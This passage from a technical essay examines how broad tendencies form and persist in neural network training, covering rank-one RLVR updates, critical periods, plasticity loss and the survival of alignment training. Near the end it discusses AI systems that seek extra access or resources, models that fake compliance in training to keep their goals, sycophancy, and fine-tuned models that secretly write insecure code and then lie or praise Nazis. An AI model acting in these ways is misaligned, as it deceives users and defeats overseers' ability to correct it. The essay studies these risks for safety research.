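Make a table with a row for each task and a column for each behavior. An entry is 1 if the behavior helps in that task, −1 if it hurts and 0 if it makes no difference. Suppose one behavior helps in every task, and each task also has a useful behavior of its own. With three tasks, the table is

| | Shared | A's own | B's own | C's own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
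| Task B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Task C | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

As with the canary and the salmon, the singular values come from counting what the rows have in common. Each task has two useful behaviors and shares one of them with every other task. Multiplying the table of counts by the pattern (1, 1, 1) gives 2 + 1 + 1 = 4 in every entry, so the shared mode has a singular value of 2, the square root of 4. Multiplying it by any pattern that sums to zero, such as (1, −1, 0), leaves the pattern unchanged, so those modes have a singular value of 1. With K tasks, the shared mode has a singular value of √(K + 1) and the others still have 1, a ratio of about 10 to 1 for 100 tasks.

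A linear network that takes the task as input and outputs the behaviors would learn the shared mode much earlier than the others. With 100 equally frequent tasks, inputs scaled to equal variance and a starting strength of 0.001, the shared mode reaches half strength at 3.4τ and the others at 23τ. Between those times, the network produces almost nothing but the shared behavior in every task. The 10-to-1 ratio describes the mode as a whole, while within any single task the shared behavior and the task's own behavior both have a strength of 1 by the end of training.

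The ratio also depends on how many other behaviors are useful for each task. If each of the 100 tasks has 35 useful behaviors of its own, the singular values are √135 ≈ 11.6 and √35 ≈ 5.9, so the shared mode is only about twice as strong as each of the others. It accounts for less than 4 percent of the table's total squared size. If each task instead has one behavior of its own, and the shared behavior helps only a tenth as much as that one, the ratio falls from 10 to 1.4.

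Even a strong shared mode extends to a new task only if that task activates inputs that the old tasks also used.

The table below compares this case with two others, again for 100 tasks with one useful behavior of their own.

| How the common behavior or goal pays | Largest singular value | All others | Pattern over tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same action helps in all 100 tasks | 10.05 | 1 | the same in every task |
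| The same action helps in 50 tasks and hurts in 50 | 10.05 | 1 | positive in half, negative in half |
| The same goal takes a different action in each task | 1.41 | 1.41 | no pattern covers all tasks |

### Helpful in half the tasks, harmful in the rest

Changing the sign of half the entries in the shared column does not change the singular values. The network still learns this mode first, but it learns to show the behavior in half the tasks and suppress it in the other half. The behavior's average reward across all tasks is zero, so training does not push the network toward a general preference for it.

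*Connect the Dots* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2026) works out a case like this for a policy that learns from reward. On each trial, the policy sees one of two contexts and chooses between two actions. Action 1 earns 0.6 in the first context and 0.4 in the second, and action 2 earns the reverse. The policy has weights that respond to the context and biases that favor an action regardless of context. If the contexts are equally common and the weights and biases all start at zero, the biases stay at zero and the policy comes to depend entirely on the context.

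An uneven mixture produces a general preference. When the first context made up 80 percent of trials, the policy was still choosing action 1 in both contexts after 800,000 updates. In theory it eventually learns to tell them apart, but an approximate solution of the equations shows that this would take more than a trillion units of time, and the simulation covered 16,000. The delay is so long because the policy receives very similar inputs in the two contexts, so its weights separate them very slowly. In the earlier example with eight common contexts and two exceptions, the exceptions recovered far sooner because each context had its own weight.

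The preference can become permanent when training includes a small penalty on the size of the weights. Chen and colleagues found that policies trained on a 60–40 mixture still did about equally well in both contexts, while those trained on a 70–30 mixture strongly favored the same action in both. A tendency can therefore become general if it helps in a clear majority of cases and the policy has trouble recognizing the exceptions.

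### The same goal by different actions

In the last row of the table, the tasks share a goal but no action. Each task then has two useful behaviors that don't help on any other task, and all the modes are equally strong.

FrozenLake-Obscure, one of the games in which Chen and colleagues trained language models, has this structure. An agent crosses a grid to reach a goal without falling into holes. It moves by choosing A, B, C or D, and each new environment assigns these letters to the four directions at random. The aim is always to reach the goal, but no letter is better than another on average. In every environment, it helps to try the letters and write down their effects for later tasks. Training rewarded each attempt partly for success on the tasks that followed it. With training, an 8-billion-parameter model's success rate rose from 18 to 45 percent on tasks it had to solve from scratch,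 and from 28 to 76 percent on the fourth task in the same environment, where it could use its own notes.

Gathering information is thus fairly close to the first row of the table, at least for language-model agents, which can read a file, run a search or ask a question in much the same way across very different tasks. Gathering information wastes steps when there is nothing to find out, so some entries would be negative.

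Acquiring resources looks more like the last row, because earning money in a trading game, getting more memory on a server and collecting wood in a building game take entirely different actions. It also partly resembles the middle row, since taking more money or access than a task allows can reduce reward.

A shared mode could still form inside the network, as the common hidden representation did in the routing task. One could also form in the text of models that write out a plan before acting. A sentence such as "first I need more access" can appear in every task even when the actions that follow differ, so the habit of planning that way could be a shared mode. This is plausible, but it is a guess about how such models learn.

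Theories of learning across many tasks can assume shared structure. Guo and Moothedath (2026), in *Provable Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, prove that an algorithm can recover the rewards of many tasks, assuming that the matrix of tasks by reward features has low rank, meaning a rank of at most half its smaller dimension. Having low rank is different from having one dominant mode. The 100-task table in the first row has one mode ten times as strong as the rest, but its rank is 100, the highest possible.

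### Keeping one component of the change

Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, studied models trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). For each weight matrix, they subtracted the weights before training from the weights after it and kept only the rank-one component of the difference, the part with the largest singular value. They scaled it up to the size of the whole change and added it to the original model. On average, the rebuilt models had 99.17 percent of the reasoning accuracy of the fully trained ones.

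The abstract lists 8 models and 7 training algorithms, while the introduction lists 13 and 10. The main experiments match the abstract's figures, and five of the seven algorithms are reinforcement learning. An appendix brings the number of algorithms to 10.

The abstract reports that over 99 percent of the gains are recovered, but Cai and colleagues measure recovery as a share of the final accuracy. If training raised accuracy from 60 to 80 percent, a model with 99 percent of the final accuracy would have 96 percent of the gain, which is still a large share for one component.

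"Rank one" applies to each matrix separately. A rank-one change σuvᵀ turns the activity h that enters a layer into the extra output

σ(v · h)u,

so v determines when the change acts and u determines what it adds. A transformer layer has seven large weight matrices, so a model with 36 layers gets 252 such changes, each with its own trigger and effect. Together they could produce one behavior or many.

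Cai and colleagues had a rank-one model write the first 20 tokens of an answer and the untrained model write the rest. This brought the untrained model close to the accuracy of the fully trained one. The words on which trained and untrained models differed were often openings such as "Alright" or turning points such as "Wait". Much of the gain therefore seems to come from starting the solution carefully, a habit that helps on nearly every math problem. In that sense, the habit resembles the shared behavior in the 100-task table, with each math problem as a task.

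Nearly all of the training data was mathematical, but one test used a game. A 4-billion-parameter model trained by playing against itself, with Kuhn poker, a simple form of poker, as the test game. By the end, it won 65 percent of its games against a Gemini model, and its rank-one version won 62 percent. Its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 math problems, rose from 45 percent early in training to 77 percent at the end, and the rank-one version also reached 77 percent. This carryover from poker to mathematics is the best sign in this work that the rank-one component is general. However, part of the rise in math accuracy may come from learning to finish an answer and present it properly, which base models often fail to do.

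### Is it special to reinforcement learning?

Cai and colleagues report that supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example answers, does not have this property. They also tested distillation, which trains a model to copy another model's answers, and DPO, which uses pairs of better and worse answers. The table shows the size of the average weight change, the rank-one component's share of it, and the rebuilt model's MATH-500 accuracy, apparently as a percentage of the fully trained model's.

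| Training method | Size of change | Rank-one share | Accuracy recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning (DAPO) | 0.01 | 19.3% | 100% |
| DPO | 0.79 | 11.4% | 62% |
| Distillation on the model's own outputs | 1.46 | 10.5% | 56% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 10.75 | 7.7% | 2.5% |
| Ordinary distillation | 21.24 | 12.6% | 1.5% |

The smaller the change to the weights, the better the recovery, with no exceptions. Recovery doesn't track the rank-one share, since ordinary distillation has the second-highest share and the worst recovery. The supervised model's score is also suspiciously low. The model it started from solved 62 percent of MATH-500 after only a twentieth of a reinforcement learning run, so the rebuilt version must have become far worse than the original. The whole supervised change was about a thousand times as large as the one from reinforcement learning, and the procedure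 had to enlarge its rank-one component 13-fold to match that size, which probably broke the model. The comparison shows that reinforcement learning changes weights very little, but it is weaker evidence that the effect is concentrated in one mode.

Cai and colleagues also tested adding single components other than the largest. Several with large singular values improved reasoning substantially, though less than the largest did. These components are perpendicular to each other, so the improvement does not depend on one particular direction in the weights.

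### What the other components do

Ye, Dang and colleagues (2026) examined the part of the change that this procedure discards in *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR*. In nearly every matrix, the first singular value was large, the next few fell quickly, and a long tail of small ones held most of the change. At its natural size, the rank-one component would be too small to have much effect, so it works only when enlarged. The 19.3 percent share in the table means it was enlarged about five times. Its share of the squared size is 3.7 percent, about the same as the shared mode's share among 100 tasks with 35 behaviors each.

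Ye and colleagues also removed the tail during training. Every ten steps, they replaced the accumulated change with its enlarged rank-one component and continued from there. A Qwen model learning number puzzles and a Llama model learning school math both earned less reward in training than with the standard method, but did only slightly worse on test problems. Ye and colleagues conclude that the tail partly fits the training problems without improving reasoning in general.

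But scores on a set of safety questions fell clearly, so they also tried removing the tail just once, after training. In four of five published models, general knowledge (MMLU) scores fell by about 3 points and safety scores by about 4. Instruction-following scores fell in three of these four and rose in the other. The fifth, a Llama model, improved by 6 points on knowledge and 21 on safety. It had also gone through supervised training, so its rank-one component didn't come from reinforcement learning alone.

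Ye and colleagues infer that the tail preserves knowledge and safety, but the loss of these abilities without it could instead come from enlarging the rank-one component. The rank-one version of one Qwen model scored 71.2 on knowledge, below both the full model (74.3) and an instruction-tuned Qwen model of the same size (74.6). An instruction-tuned model has those abilities without any tail, so we still need to explain why the enlarged component damages them. Adding the tail alone, or the rank-one component at its natural size, would help distinguish these explanations.

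In either case, the component that improves math is a poor summary of what training changed. A researcher who examined only that component could miss a change in safety-related behavior.

### Away from the strongest directions

Other studies compare the change with the original weights. In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) rebuilt each weight matrix from its largest singular values and defined the entries with the greatest magnitude as its principal weights. RLVR changed these weights less often than chance would predict, while supervised fine-tuning targeted them. Training only the principal weights gave the worst learning curve of the selections they tried. Training the non-principal weights together with low-magnitude weights came closest to ordinary training.

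RLVR also left between 36 and 92 percent of the stored weights unchanged, compared with 0.6 to 19 percent for supervised training. Much of this is due to rounding, because the usual storage format keeps only two or three significant digits. A weight near 0.02, for example, can change only in increments of about 0.00012. At the learning rate that Cai and colleagues used, an optimizer like Adam would need about 60 updates in the same direction to change such a weight. Rounding errors have no low-rank pattern, so they may also account for some of the long tail.

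A follow-up, *ISO* (Zhu, Cong and colleagues, 2026), weakens the idea that something steers RLVR away from the strongest directions. It confirmed that RLVR barely changes the singular values of the weight matrices. Restoring the original values after training, while keeping the new singular vectors, preserved most of the gains. But a random change of the same size would also barely move the singular values. On the paper's measure, where a random change scores 1, RLVR scored between 1.02 and 1.35, which is close to random, while supervised training scored between 89 and 1,364.

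These findings are compatible because the rank-one component is part of the change made by training, while the principal directions are those of the original matrix. Suppose a large weight matrix has one very strong direction, with a singular value of 10. Training adds a change with one singular value of 0.1 and a hundred of 0.05, all perpendicular to the strong direction. The matrix's largest singular value is still 10. The change's leading component is twice as strong as any other, but its Frobenius norm is only about 20 percent of the whole change's. If the leading component affects how the model starts a math problem and the others affect everything else, then all the observations hold at once.

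*GeoRA* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) applies these findings. It trains only a rank-16 addition to each matrix, with starting directions chosen from the low-magnitude and non-principal weights. In separate runs on mathematics, medicine and coding, this roughly matched full training while adjusting 0.5 percent as many parameters. Additions that started from the principal directions did nearly as well on one math competition test, scoring 22.5 percent against 23.3 percent for full training, but were less stable at high learning rates. RLVR seems to avoid the principal directions by default, though it can still learn when forced to use them.

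### How well the theory fits

If RLVR worked like a deep linear network, the strongest mode's lead would grow at first and then shrink as weaker modes caught up, as in the four-item example. Cai and colleagues found that rank-one models did slightly worse than the fully trained model at early checkpoints and matched it at later ones. They suggest that the gradients are scattered at first and later converge. This pattern could reflect the phase in which the lead grows, if RLVR usually stops before the weaker modes catch up. It does not fit the simpler explanation that a broad tendency dominates from the beginning. The poker experiment showed no such trend, and the rank-one version fell furthest behind at the end.

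The direction of the rank-one component seems to settle fairly early. Cai and colleagues used checkpoints from the first 40 percent of a run to predict the final component. The predicted component raised a model's average score from 46.3 to 53.3, compared with 53.4 after full training. This suggests steady growth in one direction, without the long wait and sudden jump of the linear theory. They also report that the component follows a nearly straight line as accuracy improves, but this is weaker evidence because the fit uses thousands of numbers to account for far fewer checkpoints, and even random vectors would fit well.

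The theory's explanation for an early dominant mode does not apply to RLVR, which starts from a trained model and normally uses a variant of Adam. Ye and colleagues offer a more direct explanation based on the fact that the gradient from each token is a rank-one matrix. But the average of many different rank-one matrices can have any rank, and each token's gradient is also rank-one in supervised training.

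A simpler account is that the untrained model can already reason well, but not reliably. Since on-policy learning strengthens what a policy already does, a small push toward the right opening may be enough to make the model reason well more consistently. The rank-one component would then activate an existing ability, and would be weak evidence about how a network forms new tendencies.

### Training on several kinds of task

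To connect rank-one dominance with the safety argument, researchers would have to repeat the measurement on a model trained with reward on many kinds of task. No one appears to have published such a measurement. Researchers have used existing mixed-domain training runs to measure other things.

Zhu and colleagues studied a model trained for over 3,000 steps on mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. Training left 38 percent of its weights unchanged, compared with 46 to 54 percent in models trained from the same starting point on math or code alone. Broader training may require changes to more weights, although this run was also unusually long. In five models with the same starting point but different training data, training changed many of the same weights, with an overlap of about 0.58, compared with about 0.43 expected by chance. This overlap doesn't mean the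 models learned the same thing, because training can change the same weight in opposite directions in two models. Updates also avoided principal weights in agents trained for web research, software repair and online shopping.

*To Mix or To Merge* (2026) gives the best evidence of what different domains have in common. It trains five specialists from one 4-billion-parameter model with RLVR, in mathematics, coding, science, instruction following and software tool use. Training on mathematics raised the score on a hard science test from 42.7 to 58.5, while training on science raised it to 53.8. On tool use, the model scored 50.1 before training. The tool-use specialist reached 59.1, but the other four stayed between 49.6 and 50.6. Mathematics, coding and science apparently share a useful component that does not by itself help with tools. A model trained on all five domains together scored 60.7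 on tool use, so the other domains helped a little once the training included tool use.

The same experiments allow a rough test for a common component. Averaging the weights of the five specialists keeps any change they all share at full strength and cuts a change that only one of them made to a fifth. The averaged model kept 53 and 68 percent of the math specialist's gains on two competition tests. It kept 34 percent of the gain on tool use, 47 and 11 percent on two tests of instruction following, and 33 and 83 percent on coding. Scores do not rise in proportion to weights, so these figures are only suggestive, but they fit several partly overlapping modes better than one mode behind all five domains.

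One could test this directly by training copies of one model on increasing numbers of equally frequent domains and measuring the ratio of the first singular value of the change to the second. In the table of tasks and behaviors, where each task has m behaviors of its own, this ratio is √(1 + K/m), which grows with the number of tasks K. If the dominant component is a switch that training on mathematics alone already turns on, adding domains should change it little.

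## Whether what is learned early becomes hard to change

A tendency that forms early matters more for safety if it also survives later training. The exact linear theory gives little reason to expect this, because early modes do not block later ones and a mode that no longer fits the data keeps changing until it does. Old learning can still delay new learning. Suppose a two-layer network has fully learned a mode of strength 1, and the data then change so that the correct strength is −1. If k, which measures the imbalance between the layers, is 0.001, the mode takes about 7.3τ to reach −0.5, while a mode starting from zero would take 3.8τ. If the pattern instead becomes useless, so that the correct strength is 0, the mode takes 9.5τ to fall to 5 percent of its strength, compared with 3τ in a one-layer network.

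In *Plastic Learning with Deep Fourier Features*, Lewandowski, Schuurmans and Machado (2024) proved that a deep linear network whose weight matrices are all diagonal converges on every task in a series under the same conditions as on a single task. They also trained ordinary linear networks with up to 16 layers on handwritten digits, giving the digits new random labels every 100 epochs. The linear networks kept learning, while ReLU networks started out better but eventually did worse than linear networks of the same depth.

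So lasting effects need another cause, and people often treat three different causes as one. A network may keep early content because later training doesn't involve it. In the linear theory, a mode whose items stop appearing gets no gradient and stays as it is. A network may also favor an early pathway over others that could have done the same job. Finally, early training may damage the network's ability to learn anything new, and this damage can remain after the early behavior is gone. This damage would not preserve an unwanted tendency, but it could make any tendency harder to correct.

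### Blurred photographs

Covering one of a kitten's eyes early in life can permanently impair its vision in that eye. Biologists call the window in which this can happen a critical period, and they usually explain it by chemical changes in the aging brain. In *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017) found a similar effect in artificial networks, which don't undergo these chemical changes.

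In one experiment, researchers blurred CIFAR-10 photographs by shrinking them from 32 by 32 pixels to 8 by 8 and enlarging them again. They trained a convolutional network first on the blurred images and then on sharp ones for 160 epochs. If the blur lasted beyond the first 40 to 60 epochs, the network never fully recovered, and its final error rate was up to three times as high as normal. In another experiment, the blur always lasted 40 epochs but began at different times. It did the most harm when it began around epoch 30, while the network was improving rapidly, and little or none when it began much later.

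The learning rate in the main experiments fell by 3 percent per epoch. After 100 epochs of blurred images, training on sharp images therefore began at about a twentieth of the original learning rate, which could by itself make early learning hard to undo. But the trends were similar with a constant learning rate, although the critical period was longer, and they were also similar with Adam. Early blur impaired deeper networks more.

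Other disturbances did much less harm. Networks that began with upside-down photographs or shuffled labels recovered fully, so what a network learns early is not always permanent. Pure noise did less lasting harm than blur, although it contains no information about the photographs. Blur apparently does more harm because the network can learn from blurred photographs, and it learns to do without fine detail.

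To see where this happened, Achille and colleagues estimated how much the output depends on the weights in each layer. Normally it depended most on the middle layers. After 100 epochs of training on blurred images, it depended most on the highest layers, and this hardly changed when training continued on sharp images. They also found that a network trained on blurred images has to memorize more of the labels. That may explain part of the lasting harm, since once the network has memorized them, little error is left to make it learn finer features.

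### Two pathways for the same task

Kleinman, Achille and Soatto (2023), in *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks*, reproduced critical periods without any nonlinearity. Their network adds the outputs of two deep linear pathways, A and B, each of which could learn the whole task alone. Let a and b be the strengths with which the pathways carry a mode whose strength in the data is s. If each pathway has D weight matrices that all carry the mode equally strongly, their equations reduce to

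τ da/dt = D a^(2−2/D) (s − a − b)  and  τ db/dt = D b^(2−2/D) (s − a − b).

As in the race between shared and separate pathways, each pathway learns only from the remaining error, so both stop when a + b = s, however they split the mode between them. Dividing one pathway's equation by the other's shows how depth affects the split. With one matrix per pathway, the difference a − b stays constant, and with two, the ratio a/b does. With three or more, the ratio of the larger to the smaller grows, so a small lead becomes a large one.

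Suppose s is 1, both pathways start at a strength of 0.001, and something blocks learning in B until A reaches 0.002. The final strengths are as follows.

| Matrices in each pathway | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| 4 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

A short block matters only if the network is deep. But if the block lasts until pathway A has learned the whole mode, A keeps all of it at any depth. A block that begins after both pathways have finished learning has no effect.

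Simulations with four matrices per pathway matched this. When Kleinman and colleagues blocked B for the first 150 epochs, A learned every mode. When the block began at epoch 400, A gained only the modes that neither pathway had learned yet, and a block that began at epoch 750 had almost no effect. They also copied a classic animal experiment by blocking B early while permanently preventing A from learning one mode. B later learned only that mode.

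In the simulations with only a temporary block, the whole network ended up with the same input-output map, so its outputs would not show which pathway became dominant. This kind of persistence fits the safety argument best. If an unwanted tendency and an intended one receive the same reward in training, whichever forms first can remove the error that would have built the other. However, its advantage lasts only while training rewards both equally. Once some task rewards one and penalizes the other, there is error again and both pathways change.

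In nonlinear networks, the effect can also reduce accuracy. In *Critical Learning Periods for Multisensory Integration in Deep Networks* (2022), Kleinman, Achille and Soatto fed the left and right halves of each photograph to separate pathways and blurred the right half early in training. When the blur lasted long enough, units in the last layer still responded almost only to the left half after another 180 epochs of training on sharp images. Accuracy fell less than this suggests, because half a photograph is often enough to identify an object.

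Early disruption harmed the network more when the task required both sources. In a video test, a transformer had to recognize an action from two frames of the same clip. Its final accuracy fell by up to 20 percent if the two frames came from unrelated clips early in training. Training a network to fill in hidden parts of one frame using the other prevented this drop, which suggests that competition between the sources caused it. Kleinman and colleagues note that deep linear networks eventually discard a poor early arrangement of this kind. They think nonlinear networks fail to do so because their loss surface is more complicated.

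### When the new data leave a choice

A linear network with a single pathway can also retain what it learned early, if the later data do not fully determine the answer. In the 2023 study, Kleinman and colleagues trained linear networks to complete a 100-by-100 table of rank 5 from 2,000 of its 10,000 entries. Starting from small weights, a three-layer network filled in the missing entries almost perfectly, because it learns strong modes first and stops once it has enough of them.

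They then trained networks on a different table of rank 10 before switching to this one. A short first stage did no harm. If it lasted long enough for the network to learn many modes, some of the extra modes that the new data didn't rule out survived 30,000 epochs on the new table, and the network filled in the missing entries less accurately. This happened even with twice as many observations as the 975 free numbers in a table of this size and rank. With 4,000 observed entries, the network always recovered the right table. Starting with a table of rank 2 or 5 also did no harm.

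### An agent that cannot use its own experience

Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) reported a more severe failure in *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a simulated four-legged robot to run with SAC, an algorithm that stores past experience and learns from it repeatedly. In one version, they updated the agent's networks 100,000 times on its first 100 data points, then continued training normally. The agent had still not recovered after almost a million new steps. They called this primacy bias and attributed it to overfitting the earliest experience.

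The data the agent collected later did not cause its poor learning. In a less extreme test, an agent that made nine updates per step also learned poorly, but a new agent with fresh weights learned quickly from the failed agent's stored experience. This suggested that resetting some or all of the network's layers to random weights from time to time, while keeping the stored data, could be a simple remedy. The table shows average scores over the middle half of runs. An Atari score of 1 is human level, and the maximum on the control tasks is 1,000.

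| Algorithm and tasks | Layers reset | Without resets | With resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPR, 26 Atari games | last of 5 | 0.380 | 0.478 |
| SAC, control from direct measurements | all | 501 | 656 |
| DrQ, control from images | last 3 of 7 | 569 | 762 |

The resets helped more when an agent reused its data more often. With 32 updates per step, they more than doubled SAC's score. They made no lasting difference on tasks the agent already learned well. Emptying the stored data at each reset hurt performance badly.

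Overfitting may be the wrong explanation, though. In *Dissecting Deep RL with High Update Ratios*, Hussing, Voelcker and colleagues (2024) repeated the overtraining test on a simpler task and looked at the agent's estimates of future reward. The estimates grew far too large even for the data the agent had trained on, whereas an overfitted agent would have predicted those rewards correctly and failed on new ones. The agent could still recover, but only slowly, because it first had to unlearn these estimates. When the researchers rescaled the features inside the value network to a fixed length, an agent given the same overtraining began learning immediately afterward. They also saw estimates grow far too large late in ordinary training, so the problem is not specific to early experience.

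Primacy bias is poor evidence that early tendencies last, because the agent's ability to learn broke down, which can happen without any early habit surviving. GRPO, a popular method for training language models, does not train a value network, so it cannot fail in this way. But on-policy learning has its own obstacle to correction, since a policy that rarely tries the right action gets little signal to change.

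### Loss of plasticity

Loss of plasticity is a gradual decline in a network's ability to learn. It differs from forgetting, in which new learning erases old. In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) looked for loss of plasticity in transformers with 5 million to 314 million parameters, not counting embeddings. They trained each model on eight languages in turn, with 5 billion tokens of each, and then repeated the cycle. After every cycle, they trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese, which was not among the eight, to measure how quickly it could still learn.

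Every model eventually became slower to learn Vietnamese. The two smallest began to decline right after the first cycle, while the one with 83 million parameters began to decline only after the seventh, at about 3,400 training tokens per parameter. Larger models began to decline later, but the delay grew less than proportionally with size. The largest improved by more than 1.5 percent before it declined. Some decline also occurred when the mix of languages stayed constant, so the decline does not require abrupt changes of task.

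Harwani and Zheng (2026), in *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models*, give the clearest example of early training doing lasting damage even after the behavior it taught is gone. They trained small networks on images with random labels and then, for much longer, on a normal task. Narrow networks ended up less accurate than networks of the same size that had started with the normal task, even though they no longer gave the random labels. In wide networks the gap almost disappeared. The narrow networks reused more of the hidden units that had been most active in the first stage, while the wide ones had other units available.

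Harwani and Zheng found a similar gap in language models with up to 1 billion parameters. Models that spent the first half of training on code, mathematics, German or Finnish predicted English less well at the end than models trained on English throughout. This comparison is weaker, because the models trained on English throughout had seen about twice as much English. Harwani and Zheng say that each half was long enough for the models to mostly converge, but some of the gap could come from the extra data.

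Longer training can also make a model more sensitive to changes in its weights. *EvoLM* (2025) describes work by Springer and colleagues in which pretraining a language model beyond a certain point had this effect. The model forgot more, and later fine-tuning gave worse results. A model can therefore become worse at learning new things without retaining old ones any better.

### Do pretrained tendencies return?

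Developers first train a language model to predict text (pretraining) and then train it to behave as an assistant (post-training). In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that further fine-tuning can quickly undo post-training. The models moved back toward their pretrained behavior, and the change slowed once they were close to it. They call this effect elasticity, and it was stronger in larger models and in models with more pretraining data. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) reports that models with more alignment training behave better at first but deteriorate faster when fine-tuned on bad examples.

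Ji and colleagues explain elasticity through data compression. Pretraining uses far more data than alignment training, so fitting the pretraining text worse would reduce a model's overall compression more than fitting the alignment data worse. But the pretraining data are no longer present during fine-tuning, so they can't directly affect the weight updates. A simpler possibility is that alignment training changes the weights only a little, and another small change can reverse it. Either way, these experiments compare a large early stage with a small late one, so the amount of training could matter more than its order.

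Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, varied the pretraining text of models with 6.9 billion parameters. For some models, about 1 percent of the text was synthetic stories and articles about AI systems. The researchers then had each model choose between an aligned and a misaligned action in thousands of short scenarios. The model pretrained without synthetic text chose the misaligned action 45 percent of the time, and the model pretrained with text about well-behaved AI systems did so 9 percent of the time. After identical post-training, and when instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the models did so 34 and 9 percent of the time. The effect of pretraining survived post-training, but the post-training was limited to about 4 billion tokens of supervised examples and a round of preference training, with no reinforcement learning.

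Bad examples did not have the same lasting effect. Training on text about misbehaving AI systems raised the misalignment rate to 51 percent before post-training, but after post-training that model was less misaligned than the one trained without synthetic text. Tice and colleagues suggest that bad behavior may be easier to train out of a model that has learned to represent it.

Timing mattered little in this study. In a separate comparison after post-training, models that had seen the good examples throughout pretraining chose the misaligned action 13.2 percent of the time. The rate was 15.2 percent for models that saw the examples only in an extra final stage, which was about 1 percent of pretraining and used a tenth as much synthetic text.

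In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) found a larger advantage for starting early. They inserted short first-person comments, based on a written set of values, into about 10 percent of pretraining documents. One model saw the comments throughout pretraining, and another saw the same ones only near the end. After identical post-training, the model that saw them throughout made fewer risky choices in moral dilemmas unlike anything in its training. The difference was about 4 percentage points for models with 1.7 billion parameters and 19 points for models with 3 billion, which also trained on five times as much text. Late comments worked at least as well as early ones in helping the model resist attempts to trick it into harmful answers.

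In both studies, however, the "early" models kept training on the relevant text until the end of pretraining. The results show that spreading the text over many contexts can help, but not that a model keeps a tendency it learned only at the start. Testing that would require removing the text after an early stage and comparing the resulting model with one trained on the same amount of text only in a later stage.

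Reinforcement learning may preserve more of the earlier model than supervised training does. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) cites evidence that on-policy learning tends to find a policy close to its starting point, which reduces forgetting. Tendencies learned from reward might also resist later fine-tuning. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) trained an OpenAI model with reinforcement learning, using 5 percent of the data to reward traits such as honesty and caution. They then fine-tuned it to give inaccurate or unsafe medical answers. Its behavior on alignment tests got worse, but less so than that of a comparison model trained without the trait data. They say more work is needed to find out why. In the models of Tice and colleagues, by contrast, good examples in pretraining did not stop narrow harmful fine-tuning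 from causing broad misbehavior.

### Evidence that later training wins

Sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, is a good test because it can earn approval on a wide range of tasks. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) tracks how OLMo-3, a 7-billion-parameter model, responds to pressure from a user throughout training. During the first two of three pretraining stages, the similarity between the model's pattern of responses and its pattern at the end of pretraining was at most 0.15. The similarity rose to 0.65 during the last stage, and much of the final pattern then carried over into post-training. Early pretraining therefore did not lock in the pattern, at least in this model.

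In a simpler setting, later reward can erase learned conduct almost at once. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) describes small simulated learners that first learn rules of conduct from people and then train in an environment that rewards only finishing the task. Before the switch, some of the neural networks broke the rules less than 1 percent of the time. After meeting each situation at most five times under the new reward, these networks broke the rules more than 99 percent of the time at every learning rate tested. When all the earlier data stayed mixed into training, which is called replay, a network that had learned to follow the rules almost perfectly kept following them. The conduct lasted because training kept reinforcing it, and learning it first gave it almost no protection.

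The linear theory would predict much the same. A broad tendency might last in practice because it still helps on most later tasks, but in that case it would also last if the network had learned it late.

Tice and colleagues mention another way that what is learned early could persist, which does not depend on how gradient descent distributes learning. A model that recognizes it is in training could behave as its developers want so that training does not change its existing preferences. An unwanted goal could then persist if it formed before the model became capable of this. They suggest that starting post-training with a model already close to the intended values could make such a goal less likely to form, but they have not tested this.

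## Whether broad tendencies later become specific to their context

A lasting tendency is less worrying if the network learns where it does not apply. In the linear theory, this happens during ordinary training. The network that at first predicted that salmon fly later stopped making that prediction, but only because the training data included a salmon that does not fly, the input identified the salmon, and training went on long enough.

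Fine-tuning experiments on language models test whether the same thing happens to behavior. Researchers train a model to behave badly in one narrow area, then check whether it also behaves badly in other areas.

### What refinement needs

A small model shows what each of these conditions contributes. Suppose someone fine-tunes a language model on bad medical advice. Let G be the strength of a general tendency to give bad answers, and N the strength of a tendency that is active only on medical questions. The model then gives bad answers with strength G + N on medical questions and G on all others. Fine-tuning usually changes a trained network only slightly, so one layer of weights is enough for a sketch. If the existing network responds to changes in the general weight with strength α and to changes in the medical weight with strength β, gradient flow on the squared error gives

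dG/dt = α²(1 − G − N)  and  dN/dt = β²(1 − G − N).

With α = 3 and β = 1, training ends at G = 0.9 and N = 0.1. The model gives bad answers about nearly everything, and more training on the same data changes nothing, because the data contains no example that contradicts the general tendency.

When half of the training questions are about other subjects and have good answers, G rises to 0.44 by time 0.4, then falls as N replaces it, reaching 0.05 at about time 9.5. If medical questions are harder to recognize, so that β is only ⅓, G doesn't fall to 0.05 until time 83. If the model cannot recognize them at all, β is zero and G settles at 0.5 on every question.

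### Narrow training, broad misbehavior

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models to write insecure code without telling the user. As Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) recount in *Conditional misalignment*, the models then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. The definition in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) requires a genuine change in behavior outside the training domain, not just a loss of capability.

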